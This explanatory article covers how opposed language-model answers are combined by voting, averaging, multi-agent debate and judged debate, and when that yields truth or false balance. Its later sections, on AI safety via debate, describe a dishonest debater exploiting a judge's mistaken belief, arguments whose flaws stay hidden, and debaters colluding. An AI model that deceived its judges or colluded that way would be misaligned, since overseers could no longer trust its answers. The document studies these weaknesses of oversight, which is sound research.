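# When combining opposed AI answers yields truth and when it yields false balance

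## Opposed answers, ways of combining them, and false balance

Procedures for combining opposed AI answers have language models (programs that write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word) produce incompatible answers to the same question, then turn those answers into one result through a vote, a judge's verdict or a new piece of writing. Developers use these procedures to catch mistakes, to grade models' work without paying people to do it, and to show users more than one view of a dispute. The result may be the correct answer, a middle position that the evidence does not support, or whatever the judge believed at the start.

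Whether combining opposed answers yields truth or false balance depends largely on the question. Two very different questions are whether human activity is the main cause of global warming since 1950, and whether voting in national elections should be compulsory, as it is in Australia.

A model can write a decent essay on either side of the warming question. The "for" essay points to the rise in carbon dioxide, the chemical signature of fossil carbon in the air, and the cooling of the upper atmosphere while the lower atmosphere warms, a pattern that greenhouse gases produce and a brighter sun would not. The "against" essay points out that the climate changed before there were factories, that the sun varies, and that climate models have gotten some details wrong. Each of these points may be true, but the essay's conclusion is false. A good combined answer is therefore "yes", with an explanation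 of why natural factors can't account for the warming (for example, satellite measurements since the late 1970s show no rise in the sun's output that could explain it). The question is settled, meaning that its answer is known or the evidence is overwhelming, even if the public disputes it. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, cite several studies that put agreement among relevant experts at 97%, though on the slightly weaker claim that humans contribute to climate change.

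On compulsory voting, the "for" essay argues that compulsion raises turnout, most of all among the poor and the young, so that parties can no longer ignore them. The "against" essay replies that the right to vote includes the right not to, and that people forced to vote do so carelessly. A good combined answer here reports what research shows about turnout, acknowledges where the research is thin, and explains which value each side puts first, without picking a winner. Such a question is contested, meaning that informed people differ over it because of values or inconclusive evidence. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) makes the same distinction when testing models. It puts value-laden items in a separate set from claims a model should assert plainly, such as that human activity is the dominant driver of post-1950 warming.

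### Where the opposition comes from

Opposed answers are two or more model outputs that support incompatible conclusions on the same question. They can arise by chance, because a model normally generates text partly at random. If it is asked the same question twenty times, it may answer "yes" eighteen times and "no" twice.

Opposed answers can also come from assigned stances, which are positions a model is told to defend regardless of what it would otherwise have answered. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, needed pairs of opposed answers for models to judge, so they prompted a model to write up to 100 words for each side. They then used another copy of the model as a critic to make sure that neither answer conceded anything to the other. Commercial systems also allow assigned stances. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's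 model Claude should behave, lets businesses switch off Claude's default balance on controversial topics when they want one-sided material for debate practice.

On the page, an "against" essay that turned up by chance and one written to order may look identical. Their value as evidence is quite different, and a little probability theory shows why. An observation supports a conclusion to the extent that it is more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false:

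odds after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of it if the conclusion is false)

Suppose a model that is free to answer either way says "yes" to 90% of true statements of some kind and to 30% of false ones. Its "yes" then triples the odds that a statement is true. Now suppose the model is instructed to "argue that human activity is not the main cause". An obedient model will almost certainly write that essay whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is one and the essay doesn't change the odds.

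So the existence of an answer written to order is no evidence for its conclusion. Its arguments may be. An advocate can bring up a measurement that the reader had never heard of, and the reader can check the measurement without caring who mentioned it or why. Weak arguments carry some information as well: if a capable model, told to make the best case it can, comes back with nothing better than "the climate has always changed", that is some reason to suspect that no better case exists. (Only some reason, since the model may have missed it.)

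Free samples from one model tend to be wrong on the same questions, and so do different models. Because of these correlated errors, twenty answers from one model provide less evidence than twenty independent answers would, and counting answers can improve accuracy only up to a limit, however many are counted.

### Ways of combining

Aggregation combines answers by a fixed rule, such as a vote or an average, without weighing the reasons behind them. The simplest version, self-consistency, samples many answers from one model and takes the most frequent. In multi-agent debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, usually with a vote at the end.

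In adjudication, a human or machine judge reads the opposed answers and picks one or declares a tie. In the best-known form, judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Radharapu and colleagues describe judged debate as a zero-sum game, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. In their version, two copies of a model argue for three rounds and a third copy acts as judge. Researchers find out what the second debater contributes by comparing judged debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues one answer to the judge without an opponent.

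Synthesis has no winner. A model reads the opposed answers and writes one new answer out of them.

The source of the opposition limits which of these methods can work. When a designer assigns the stances, voting is pointless because the count only reflects how many advocates the designer assigned to each side. With one essay per side, the vote is tied on the warming question, on compulsory voting and on whether the Earth is flat. Only a procedure that examines the reasons can extract information from such a pair, and the result also depends on whether the judge's instructions reward truth, argument quality, neutrality or approval by both sides.

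### Four results that look like a middle

People describe several quite different results as "meeting in the middle".

A compromise answer takes a position between the opposed ones. On warming, it would be "human activity and natural variation contribute about equally", which is a new factual claim and as false as denying human-caused warming. On voting, it might be "require people to attend the polling station, but let them hand in a blank paper", which may or may not be good policy and needs its own defence. A compromise is right when the reasons support a position between the two answers, as when two equally careful measurements of one quantity give 3 and 5, but being in the middle is not itself a reason to accept it.

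A declared tie means only that the judge could not separate the two texts by the criterion in use. A judge may rightly call two essays on warming tied for clarity of argument even though one conclusion is overwhelmingly more likely to be true than the other.

A report of both sides describes who holds each view and why, without taking a position. This suits contested questions, where Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus" and to keep to factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics. A report can also be right on a settled question, as long as it makes clear how lopsided the support is.

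Lastly, there is a calibrated probability near one half. A forecaster is calibrated if about half of the statements to which she gives a 50% probability turn out to be true. A probability near one half suits a factual proposition with evenly matched evidence, such as whether compulsory voting would raise a particular party's share of the vote in a particular country. It doesn't suit the question "should voting be compulsory?", because it implies a hidden fact that better data would uncover, and much of that disagreement is not about facts. A five-to-five split among ten samples is also not a probability of one half unless someone has checked that the model's splits track how often it is right.

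Even careful researchers confuse these results. McAllister and colleagues sorted newspaper articles on climate using a codebook with a category labelled with the claim that human influence and natural variability "equally contribute". They also use it for articles that present the scientific consensus alongside its opponents' views. Most articles in the category report both sides, although its label describes a compromise answer.

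### False balance in the press

False balance is presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence clearly favours one. The term comes from criticism of journalism, and much of the discussion goes back to one count of newspaper articles. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading American newspapers for "global warming" and found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002. They read 636 of them and found that 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of those 340, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to purely natural fluctuation, 35.29% gave both sides but stressed the human contribution, 6.18% stressed the doubts, and 5.88% presented the human contribution alone.

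According to the paper, the 35.29% of coverage that mentioned both views and made clear which one the evidence favoured was closer to the science than any other group, including the last. The problem was therefore how much weight coverage gave the minority view, not that it mentioned the view at all.

Drawing on earlier media research, Boykoff and Boykoff explain that good newspapers do this because reporters on deadline have neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim, so they quote someone from each side instead. They also quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought that giving both sides equal weight was a proper safeguard on political and social issues but a source of error on scientific ones. A program follows the same practice when it requests one answer "for" and one "against" before anyone has looked at the evidence.

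The 2004 figures are out of date. McAllister and colleagues later coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) represented the science accurately, 150 (under 6%) showed false balance, and 113 played down or denied the human role. They conclude that it is time to retire blanket statements about "balanced" climate coverage. The drop from 53% to 6% is too large to put down to coding alone, but it is only a rough measure of change because the two studies differ in newspapers, countries and coding.

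Counting articles also cannot show what readers conclude from them. Inkstain's blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) raised this problem early, citing surveys in which the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. Experiments on readers are better evidence here, and Koehler (2016) ran a demanding set in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*. He gave every participant the exact distribution of expert opinion. In the main comparison, half of them also saw one comment from an expert on each side, and he told them how he had picked the comments.

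In the largest test of real policy issues, 393 people each saw one statement that a panel of economists had voted on:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
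| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Participants then judged how far the experts agreed. One item asked for the chance that two panel members picked at random would share an opinion, which can be calculated from the table as about 87% for the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35% for the minimum wage. Yet participants who had also read the paired comments distinguished less sharply between the high-agreement issues and the divided ones. Nearly all of this effect was on the high-agreement issues, where they saw less consensus than there was and were less inclined to think it sufficient to guide government policy. Putting the table before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

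Three experiments with film reviews had similar results. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films, and some also read an excerpt from the most positive and the most negative review. Those who read the excerpts were worse at telling the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones than those who saw only the counts. The difference was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, where Koehler made participants pay attention to each excerpt by having them rate it.

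He considers several explanations. Readers may not account for how a comment was selected when they weigh it. Two opposed comments may suggest two camps, which pulls estimates toward the midpoint. Or the disagreement may leave readers with a general feeling of uncertainty. His data are not enough to choose among these explanations. The effects were also modest, and he measured what people thought the experts believed, on subjects few participants would have felt strongly about.

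None of Koehler's topics came from natural science. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes a study on climate change, which found that both-sides reporting can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, readers gave the contrarian view less weight after a statement stressing the broader agreement among experts. This is compatible with Koehler's finding that readers were misled even when they had exact figures. Everyone in his experiments had the figures, so he measured the distortion that remained. A statement of the weight of evidence probably reduces the effect of a matched pair without removing it.

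### Disputed questions and mixed questions

Calling an answer false balance requires knowing that the question is settled, and public disagreement is a poor guide to that. Radharapu and colleagues built a benchmark of "no-consensus" questions. Where they had records of people's votes, they generally kept a question only if no answer had drawn more than 70% of them. They took other questions from public controversies and topics on which web pages conflict, including "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" But if the question is whether everyone alive descends only from one couple who lived a few thousand years ago, genetic evidence shows that the answer is no, and a neutral reply would be false balance.

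Many questions are part fact and part value. Boykoff and Boykoff also measured how newspapers covered what should be done about warming. They classed 78.20% of 367 articles as balanced between cautious or voluntary steps and urgent or mandatory ones, and they counted this balance as bias too. The journalist John Fleck objected, in Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), that science can establish the cause of warming but cannot by itself settle what a society ought to do about it. By then Maxwell Boykoff had come to hold much the same view. In 2008 he wrote about a presidential debate whose moderator had asked the candidates whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". He said that scientists agree on the human contribution, but that the seriousness of the threat is a "judgment call".

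Fleck's objection seems right, and it also applies in the other direction. Whether voting should be compulsory is contested, but whether compulsory voting with enforced fines raises turnout is a factual question, and there is strong evidence that it does. Presenting "it raises turnout" and "it makes no difference" as two respectable opinions would create false balance, even though the larger question deserves a report of both sides.

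## What theory says about voting and averaging

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies when a question has two possible answers and each voter independently has the same chance of picking the right one. If that chance is above one half, the majority vote of three or more people (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

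Take five voters who are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which voters are right. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further.

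Questions for language models often have more than two possible answers, and then the right answer can win without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the most frequent answer among enough independent voters is almost certainly right, provided that each voter is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer. With four options, a voter who picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time meets this condition.

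### Errors that voters share

The independence condition is difficult to meet. Twenty samples from one model on one question are independent in a narrow sense, since the first answer does not change the chances for the second. But the chance of a right answer varies from question to question. Two models could both score 60% on a test of yes-or-no questions. If the first has a 60% chance on every question, a majority vote over many samples gets nearly every question right. If the second is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its vote scores 60% however many samples are taken. Voting over samples finds a model's most common answer, so it helps on questions where that answer is right and the model sometimes gives the wrong one.

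Real models fall between these extremes, and *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple way to describe where. Each model in a panel answers each question once. A question's difficulty sets the probability p that any given member answers it correctly. The more p varies between questions, the more the members' errors correlate. Each question also has one wrong answer that members may share. A member that errs gives that answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer of its own.

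If the five voters from the first example still average 60% but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their majority is right 61% of the time under this model, instead of 68%. (This assumes two possible answers, so all wrong votes are for the same one.) Adding voters can raise this to at most about 62%, because on the other 38% of questions each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The worst case is a panel that agrees unanimously on the same wrong answer. For a panel of M members, Liu's formula for how often this happens is:

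floor = s^M × the average over all questions of (1 − p)^M

The first factor is the chance that all the voters choose the shared wrong answer when they are all wrong, and the second is the chance that they are all wrong. With independent errors, all five voters would be wrong on only 1% of questions (0.4⁵). With a correlation of 0.5, they would all be wrong on 17%. If s is 0.8, they agree on the same wrong answer in about a third of those cases, which sets a minimum error rate of 5.5%. No vote can detect these errors, because the panel looks the same as when it is unanimously right.

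Liu compared the formula with results from four models from different developers. The measured floor was 0.4% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, where the formula gave 0.6%, and 3.0% on the graduate science questions of GPQA, where the formula also gave 3.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the measured floor was 14.3% and the formula gave 15.5%. Wrong answers coincide more often on that test because of its ten-option format. When the four models agreed unanimously, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared science errors came from tendencies all four models shared, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

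The match is impressive, but the formula's inputs come from questions with known answers, so nobody can calculate the floor for questions whose answers are unknown. The panel also got 37% of the GPQA questions right, which is low for models of this strength, so its floor there may not apply to other set-ups. Using different models reduces the correlation between errors but doesn't eliminate it. The average correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models from different developers.

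Low correlation between errors is not enough to make a vote informative. Two advocates assigned opposite stances are never wrong on the same question, but their vote always ties, so it carries no information.

### Averaging probabilities

When models give probabilities instead of plain answers, the obvious way to combine them is to average them. Averaging alone can create false balance.

Suppose the odds that a drug works are even at the start. A large trial produces results that are 20 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. A small, independent study produces results that are twice as likely if it doesn't. Someone who has both results multiplies the odds by 20 and then by one half, which gives 10 to 1, or about 91%. If one model is given only the trial and another only the small study, their estimates are 95% and 33%, which average 64%.

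All the evidence together strongly supports the drug, but averaging produces a probability not far from 50%. From a starting point of 50%, the 33% reflects weak evidence against the drug, which should lower the 95% only to 91%. The average instead gives this weak evidence the same weight as the large trial, much as a reporter does by quoting one expert from each side.

Averaging also fails when the evidence agrees. If two independent studies each favour the drug 2 to 1, each alone justifies a probability of 67%, and together they justify 80% (4 to 1), but the average stays at 67%. Averaging works well for two equally careful measurements of a length, where the second measurement makes the estimate more certain but leaves it in the middle. A probability, however, is itself a degree of certainty, so independent evidence that agrees should push it beyond both separate values.

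Multiplying can also go wrong if the starting odds are counted twice. Suppose only one drug in eleven of this type works, so the starting odds are 1 to 10. The trial alone gives 2 to 1, and the small study alone gives 1 to 20. Multiplying those two results gives 1 to 10, but each already includes the starting odds. The correct calculation includes the starting odds once and multiplies them by the strength of each piece of evidence, which gives even odds (1/10 × 20 × 1/2).

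Averaging is the better rule when the answers are noisy readings of the same evidence. Suppose a model is given the same trial report twice and estimates a probability of 80% the first time and 60% the second. Multiplying the odds would give 6 to 1, or 86%, which is more confident than either answer even though the second reading added no evidence. Averaging gives 70% and cancels some of the noise. With four readings whose errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of the average is half that of a single reading. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the readings share.

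Most opposed answers fall between these two cases. Two essays on a drug may cite some of the same trials and some different ones, and the probabilities they give do not show how much their evidence overlaps. No fixed rule for combining two probabilities can therefore be right in general, so someone has to look at the reasons behind them.

### Discussion that changes nothing on average

In multi-agent debate, models read one another's answers before the final vote. Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this discussion does not change any model's expected accuracy. Each model's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

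In their model, every agent attaches a positive weight to each possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. (Strictly, the agent first draws a set of probabilities at random from a distribution with these weights, but their averages equal these fractions.) After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every neighbour that gave that answer, counting itself as a neighbour.

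The main step of the proof is short. Let p be the agent's probability of answering correctly, S its total weight, and N the number of answers it sees. Its weight on the right answer is then pS. If its neighbours have the same average belief p, it can expect Np of the N answers to be right. So:

expected new belief = (pS + Np) ÷ (S + N) = p

For example, suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The chance that all five answer correctly is 8%, and that outcome would raise every agent's belief in the right answer to 80%. The chance that only one answers correctly is also 8%, and that outcome would lower the belief to 40%. Across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, the average belief stays at 60%.

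The theorem is about individual agents' beliefs, so a vote can still do worse after the discussion than before it. In this example, a vote is right 68% of the time at the start, as in Condorcet's case, and 67% of the time after one round. By then the agents have all read the same five answers, so their beliefs have moved together and their errors are no longer independent.

The proof assumes symmetry, meaning that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. This holds when the agents are identical and everyone sees everyone. It can fail when they sit in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours, because they then read different answers and drift apart. Even this drift doesn't favour the truth. If all the agents start with the same belief, the expected value of their later beliefs, calculated at the start, equals that belief on any network, because each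 update is only a weighted average. For a fully connected group of different agents, Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is a martingale if all the agents have the same total weight. Individual agents can still gain or lose as each moves towards the rest.

Real models fit the theorem only roughly. When five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, discussed medical questions for five rounds, their average accuracy stayed at 80%. On 126 formal logic questions, accuracy fell from 49% to 40%, whereas a martingale would not fall on average.

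The theorem's most important assumption is arguably that agents only count one another's answers. An agent in this model registers that three others said "yes" but ignores their reasons. The theorem therefore leaves open whether agents that can recognise a good argument would benefit from hearing one.

### Discussion that favours the right answer

A process can improve on a martingale only if it gives right answers more weight than wrong ones. An agent that never abandoned a right answer would have this effect, but building one would require the answer key.

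Confidence is a more practical source of extra weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the same belief model but let each agent state its confidence. The other agents then add that number, instead of one, to the weight of its answer. Suppose agents in the example above state a confidence of 0.9 when they are right and 0.3 when they are wrong. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to 68% in one round. It would fall if agents were more confident when they were wrong.

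Zhu and colleagues present this as a theorem that requires only that confidence be higher, on average, for right answers. That condition is not quite enough. Their proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, and one can construct cases that meet the condition but in which the belief falls. The theorem holds under the slightly stronger condition that, for any level of confidence, a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to exceed it.

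Whether models meet even the weaker condition has to be tested, and models tend to be overconfident. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models on hard questions and found values of 58% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training the models to state better-calibrated confidence raised both to about 76%. So the drift towards truth depends on training, at least for models like these.

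They also propose making the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping a set of five with as many different answers as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. Their proof that it improves the outcome assumes that more distinct answers raise the chance of success, which is doubtful when agents only count answers. If eight of the ten samples are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the varied set has three right answers and two wrong ones, so the share of right answers drops from 80% to 60%.

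Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, go further and offer a proof that debate beats a vote taken at the start. Their agents reason about "concepts", which are ways of understanding the question, and treat each response as evidence for one concept or another. The proof rests on these conditions:

- The true concept produces right answers more often than any other concept does.
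- The question itself is likelier under the true concept than under any other.
- No agent rules out any concept completely.
- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one response in the first round fits the true concept better than any other.

The last condition supplies a correct "seed", which the discussion is supposed to amplify. Because these agents multiply evidence instead of adding votes, one good argument could in principle outweigh several bad ones, but a seed alone does not guarantee this. If one response favours the true concept 2 to 1 and four others favour the same false concept 2 to 1, the responses together favour the false one 8 to 1. The argument that accuracy rises in every round does not rule out such cases.

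A second problem with the comparison to voting is that the proof assumes the first vote is at most slightly more accurate than the average agent, and that this advantage becomes negligible in large groups. By the jury theorem, the opposite is true for independent agents. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a vote is 8 points more accurate than the average agent in a group of five and 38 points more accurate in a group of 101. At best, the argument shows that discussion can improve on the average agent's first answer, which is a much weaker claim than beating a vote. The fourth condition is also hard to meet once the agents have read one another's responses. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, groups of seven moved within two rounds towards all being right or all being wrong, and the debate did not always beat the vote.

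In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) reconcile the two theorems by applying them to different situations. Discussion is neutral when information flows symmetrically between similar agents, and corrective when some response carries a better signal that the other agents can pick up. They accept the proof by Hu and colleagues without questioning it, but the distinction is useful without that proof. It suggests holding a discussion only when there is something to correct.

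In their system, one leading model answers first and consults another only when it is unsure. They prove that its accuracy rises by at least the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often a consulted model then supplies a correct seed, and how much seeing the seed helps. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof assumes that seeing a correct seed helps and that consulting does no harm when there is none, but it remains uncertain whether a model can tell a correct seed from a persuasive mistake.

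### Opinions that stay within their starting range

Older models, developed by sociologists and mathematicians for human groups, describe discussion as repeated averaging. In the DeGroot model, each person moves part of the way towards their neighbours' opinions in every round. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds stubbornness by also pulling each person back towards their initial opinion.

In the drug example, if one agent starts at 95% and the other at 33%, and each moves halfway towards the other, both reach 64%, the simple average, after one round under DeGroot. Under Friedkin-Johnsen, if each new opinion is half this compromise and half the agent's own starting opinion, they settle at about 80% and 49% and never agree.

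In both models, every new opinion is a weighted average of earlier ones, so no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. Two agents that each start at 67% on independent evidence will stay at 67%, although their combined evidence justifies 80%. If groups of language models behaved this way, their discussions would cancel noise well but pool evidence poorly.

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tested whether they do. They gave ten sets of symptoms to groups of three agents, all copies of the same model. Each agent ranked its top five diseases with probabilities, then revised them over five rounds after seeing one other agent's previous answer. Repeating each case three times with each of three open models made 90 runs.

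In some runs the probability of the correct disease rose well above where any agent had started. In one, it climbed from 60% to 93%. To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor to the averaging models, meaning a fixed belief that keeps pulling an agent towards it whatever the others say:

change in opinion = pull towards the neighbour + pull towards the hidden anchor

If the anchor lies outside the range of starting opinions, the agent's opinion can leave that range too. The equation reduces to the Friedkin-Johnsen model when the anchor equals the agent's starting opinion.

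Nobody observes the anchor directly, so they estimated it from the runs. Adding parameters to a model can't worsen its best fit to the data used to set them, so they fitted each version on two repetitions of a case and used it to predict the third. The scores below are the share of the variation in round-to-round changes that each version explained in the third repetition. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average change.

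| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Runs that passed the starting range by over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

Only Llama clearly needed an anchor. For gpt-oss, the anchor made predictions much worse, and simple averaging did better but also explained little. For Qwen, the anchor version predicted best in seven of the ten cases, but its average score was no higher. The estimated strength of the pull was similar in all three models. Llama differed in its anchor's position, which was clearly outside the starting range in 92% of its runs.

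Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model and one task, and that the estimates for single runs are so imprecise that many are consistent with no anchor. The contrast between the models also depends on the 10-point threshold, since with a 2-point threshold all three left the range in about 75% of runs. They interpret the anchor as a prior belief that the model acquired in training, but they did not look inside the models to check.

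Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that an agent at 60% treats agreement from a copy of itself as new evidence and becomes more confident, even though the copy has no additional information. Multiplying together six odds of 1.5 to 1 gives about 92%, close to the 93% peak in one run. Treating the agreement as new evidence would be double counting, which is why multiplying odds is the wrong rule for repeated readings of the same evidence.

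Under either explanation, leaving the starting range doesn't indicate that a group is getting closer to the truth. Llama's groups moved the most, but they ended with the correct disease ranked first in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 for each of the other two models.

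## What theory says about a judge who hears both sides

Unlike voting and most mathematical models of group discussion, a debate lets a judge weigh the reasons behind the answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided.

In the debate game, two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, but the copies choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. Training rewards winning, and the aim is a model that opens with an answer it can defend against its own best objections. After training, users can take that first answer and skip the debate. The theory is therefore mainly about what such training rewards, and it applies less directly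 to two ordinary chatbots that a user tells to disagree.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm this for any given setting. Their example is a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds better until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Good debaters go straight to the most damaging point and follow it until they reach something the judge can check, so the judge never hears every argument about every destination.

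### From a large claim to one small check

Counting prime numbers is a more exact example of this narrowing. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must divide the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half whose count he disputes.

| Disputed claim | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
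|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 has 7 primes | 0–7: 4, 8–15: 3 | 4, 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 has 3 | 8–11: 2, 12–15: 1 | 1, 1 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 has 2 | 8–9: 1, 10–11: 1 | 0, 1 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 has 1 | 8: 0, 9: 1 | 0, 0 | 9 |

The judge only has to confirm that each pair of counts adds up and that 9 is not prime. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but at every split at least one half would still have been wrong. If she had said six and split the count truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute over a million numbers takes about twenty splits, and the judge still tests a single number.

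Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their judge is any procedure whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Given one proposed solution, such a judge can handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. They prove that if two perfect debaters argue in front of a suitable judge of this kind, the debate solves every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. They call the result an analogy, since its debaters have unlimited computing power and its judge never makes a mistake.

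They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The truthful program won on 88.9% of the images when its opponent had to name its digit at the start, and on 74.4% when it didn't.

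### When the assumptions fail

The judge has to be right about the final step. Suppose the judge of the prime-counting debate believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can claim one prime too many and always put the extra one in the half that contains 91. Bob's honest objections then lead to 91, and the judge rules for Alice. If she had given the true count, Bob could have won by steering the debate to 91 himself. One false belief among a million decides the result, even though the judge would almost always be right about a number picked at random.

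Real judges have many such beliefs. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

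The debaters also have to be about equally able. If Bob identifies the wrong half 90% of the time, he gets all twenty splits right in only 12% of debates. If he makes a single mistake, Alice is left defending a true count and wins. Irving and colleagues would use the same model on both sides to keep the match even. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a stronger debater may win even from a position that favours the weaker one, and that debaters may collude if the game is not zero-sum. Matching the debaters is not enough if neither knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found, in experiments with model judges, that a critic helped only when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims.

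Lastly, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw. If Bob knows Alice's total is wrong but has to guess which half contains the error, he has about a one in a million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes described this problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test and knows that she is wrong, but neither of them knows which range contains a factor, so he cannot tell which one to dispute. To the judge, this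 looks the same as a sound argument in which Bob can find no error. The problem also arose unprompted in Barnes's experiments.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, and Bob points to a wrong step. An honest debater then needs only moderate computing power, even against a far more powerful opponent. The drawback is the length of the argument. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document in advance how and why every part works, even though the human may check only one step.

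Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 response, still has Alice divide her claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, he estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until a human checks a small claim. If she is right about the direction, she earns more the further off his estimate was.

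Suppose one part in ten is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. She gains almost nothing, and Bob wins when neither can find the flaw.

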